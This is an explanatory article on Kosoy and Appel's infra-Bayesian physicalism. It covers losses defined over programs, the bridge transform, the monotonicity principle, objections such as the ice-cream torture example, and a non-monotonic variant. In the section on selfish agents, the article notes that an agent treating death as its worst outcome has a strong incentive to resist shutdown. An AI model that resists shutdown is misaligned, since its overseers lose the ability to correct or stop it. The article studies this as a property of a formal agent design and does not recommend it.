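Suppose the guard robot has loss 0 if the world runs the computations that make up ten more years of the person's life, and loss 1 otherwise. Shielding the person has an expected loss of 0.1, and staying back has one of 0.8. The robot's own program stops if it shields the person, but the loss doesn't depend on whether that program keeps running, so the robot prefers to shield them.

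Kosoy and Appel define losses over programs. The set of programs is the same in every hypothesis, so the goal keeps its meaning when the agent changes its theory of physics. If losses were defined over physical states, the agent would need a separate rule for finding people in each hypothesis, since one might describe particles and another quantum fields. Defining losses over programs also avoids the restriction on instrumental rewards, which can depend only on what the agent could find out for itself. Someone still has to specify which computations make up a person's life.

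This approach requires accepting computationalism, the view that a faithful simulation of something is as good as the original. The robot would then have no reason to save the person if a computer elsewhere were certain to run the same ten years of their life. Extra copies make no difference either. Kosoy argues that there is no clear way to count them, since a computer that performs each step twice to catch errors might count as one copy or two. Someone who thinks that the particular person in front of the robot matters will not accept this goal.

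### Why a selfish agent must rank death worst

The bridge transform limits how likely it is that a program is *not* running, but it never rules out that the program is running. Even if the lamp does not depend on the program's output, a more detailed description might show that something inside the lamp does, and Kosoy's agents allow for the possibility that such details always exist.

This has a strange effect on an agent that prepares for the worst.

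| How the lamp behaves | Worst expected loss if the agent wants the program to run | Worst expected loss if the agent wants it not to run |
|---|---|---|
| It always shows the output | 0 | 1 |
| It shows the output with probability 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| It never depends on the output | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants a program to run can reduce its loss by repairing the computer that runs it. An agent that wants the program not to run gains nothing by destroying the computer, because in the worst case the program is still running somewhere, so its preference doesn't affect its choices. Every agent of this kind therefore behaves as if running more programs could never make things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

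For a selfish agent, it follows that death is the worst outcome. Suppose the only experiences the agent can have are seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its losses, for fixed outputs, must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}),$$

and the same holds with green in the middle. Having no experiences has the highest loss, even if the red room is a torture chamber.

Kosoy and Appel give a specific loss function that works this way. If $h$ is a history that the agent has lived through and $d$ is a complete life that begins with $h$, then

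$$L_{\text{selfish}} = \min_h \max_{d} L(d).$$

An agent that dies early gets the loss of the worst life that could have followed. For example, suppose each of ten years has a loss between 0 and 1, and the agent had a loss of 0 in each of the first three. If it dies now, each of the remaining seven years counts as a loss of 1, so its total is 7. If it lives on with a loss of 0.9 per year, its total is 6.3, so it prefers to live.

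Unlike an agent that values death at 0, an agent that values death as equal to the worst possible continuation does not become suicidal if a designer adds a constant to every year's loss, because the worst continuation gets worse too. The drawback is that it has a strong incentive to resist being shut down.

The formula takes the minimum loss across copies, so only the best-off copy counts. If one copy of the robot has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 8, the overall loss is 2. Making another copy can therefore never raise the overall loss, however badly that copy fares.

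The principle allows an unselfish robot to sacrifice itself. A robot that values only the person's life can accept its own destruction, because the computations it values continue. But it cannot have a reason to sacrifice itself to stop something bad. For example, it would see no benefit in destroying a machine that was simulating people in agony.

### Objections and a version without monotonicity

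Kosoy tells Filan that monotonicity is the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory. Most people can imagine a life worse than death or a world worse than an empty one, and they make plans to avoid both.

Kosoy and Appel considered several explanations, including that humans may not be perfect physicalists and that the formalism may be wrong. They also suggested that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, since it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank apparent death above the worst possible life. This last explanation is not very satisfying, because someone who is sure there is no afterlife can still wish to escape torture by dying.

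*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* argues that the problem is not specific to physicalism. In its example, an agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it assumes that vast numbers of identical people are already being tortured in places it cannot see. If each further copy adds less badness than the one before, one more hardly matters. For example, if badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, going from none to one adds 1, while adding one more to a trillion adds only about 0.0000005. The agent does not assume that the ice cream already exists elsewhere, because that would be good news, so it accepts the bargain.

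According to a reply in the comments, this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes that assumption, but other infra-Bayesian theories don't have to. The objection therefore applies only to agents with unbounded uncertainty about hidden parts of the world.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by replacing the bridge transform with a "conservative" one. Roughly, the new transform assumes that the world runs no more computations than the hypothesis requires. In the lamp example, an agent that wants the program not to run has expected losses of 1, 0.7 and 0 in the three rows of the table, instead of 1 in every row, so it has a reason to disconnect the computer. A selfish agent no longer has to rank death worst, and its loss can depend on all its copies instead of only the best-off one.

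Under the original transform, making a hypothesis more precise never introduces new possibilities. The conservative transform loses this useful property. Suppose an agent starts with no idea what a program outputs or how the output relates to the world. The conservative transform leads it to conclude confidently that the world is not running the program. If the agent then adopts the more precise hypothesis that the output is 1, the transform implies that the world is running the program, which the agent had just ruled out. The original transform allows both possibilities from the start. A conjecture in the same reply, in the comments on the ice cream argument, is that the property lost here is important for learning, though nobody knows whether it is necessary.

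The 2025 post describes the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy had earlier suggested to Filan that a first result might show that if an agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in without incurring any loss, its overall loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start. The guard robot cannot run such an experiment on the years after its destruction, but a physicalist hypothesis can connect those years to what the robot tests beforehand, since the same physics applies to both. No one has yet proved whether the robot would learn that connection reliably or how much evidence it would need.
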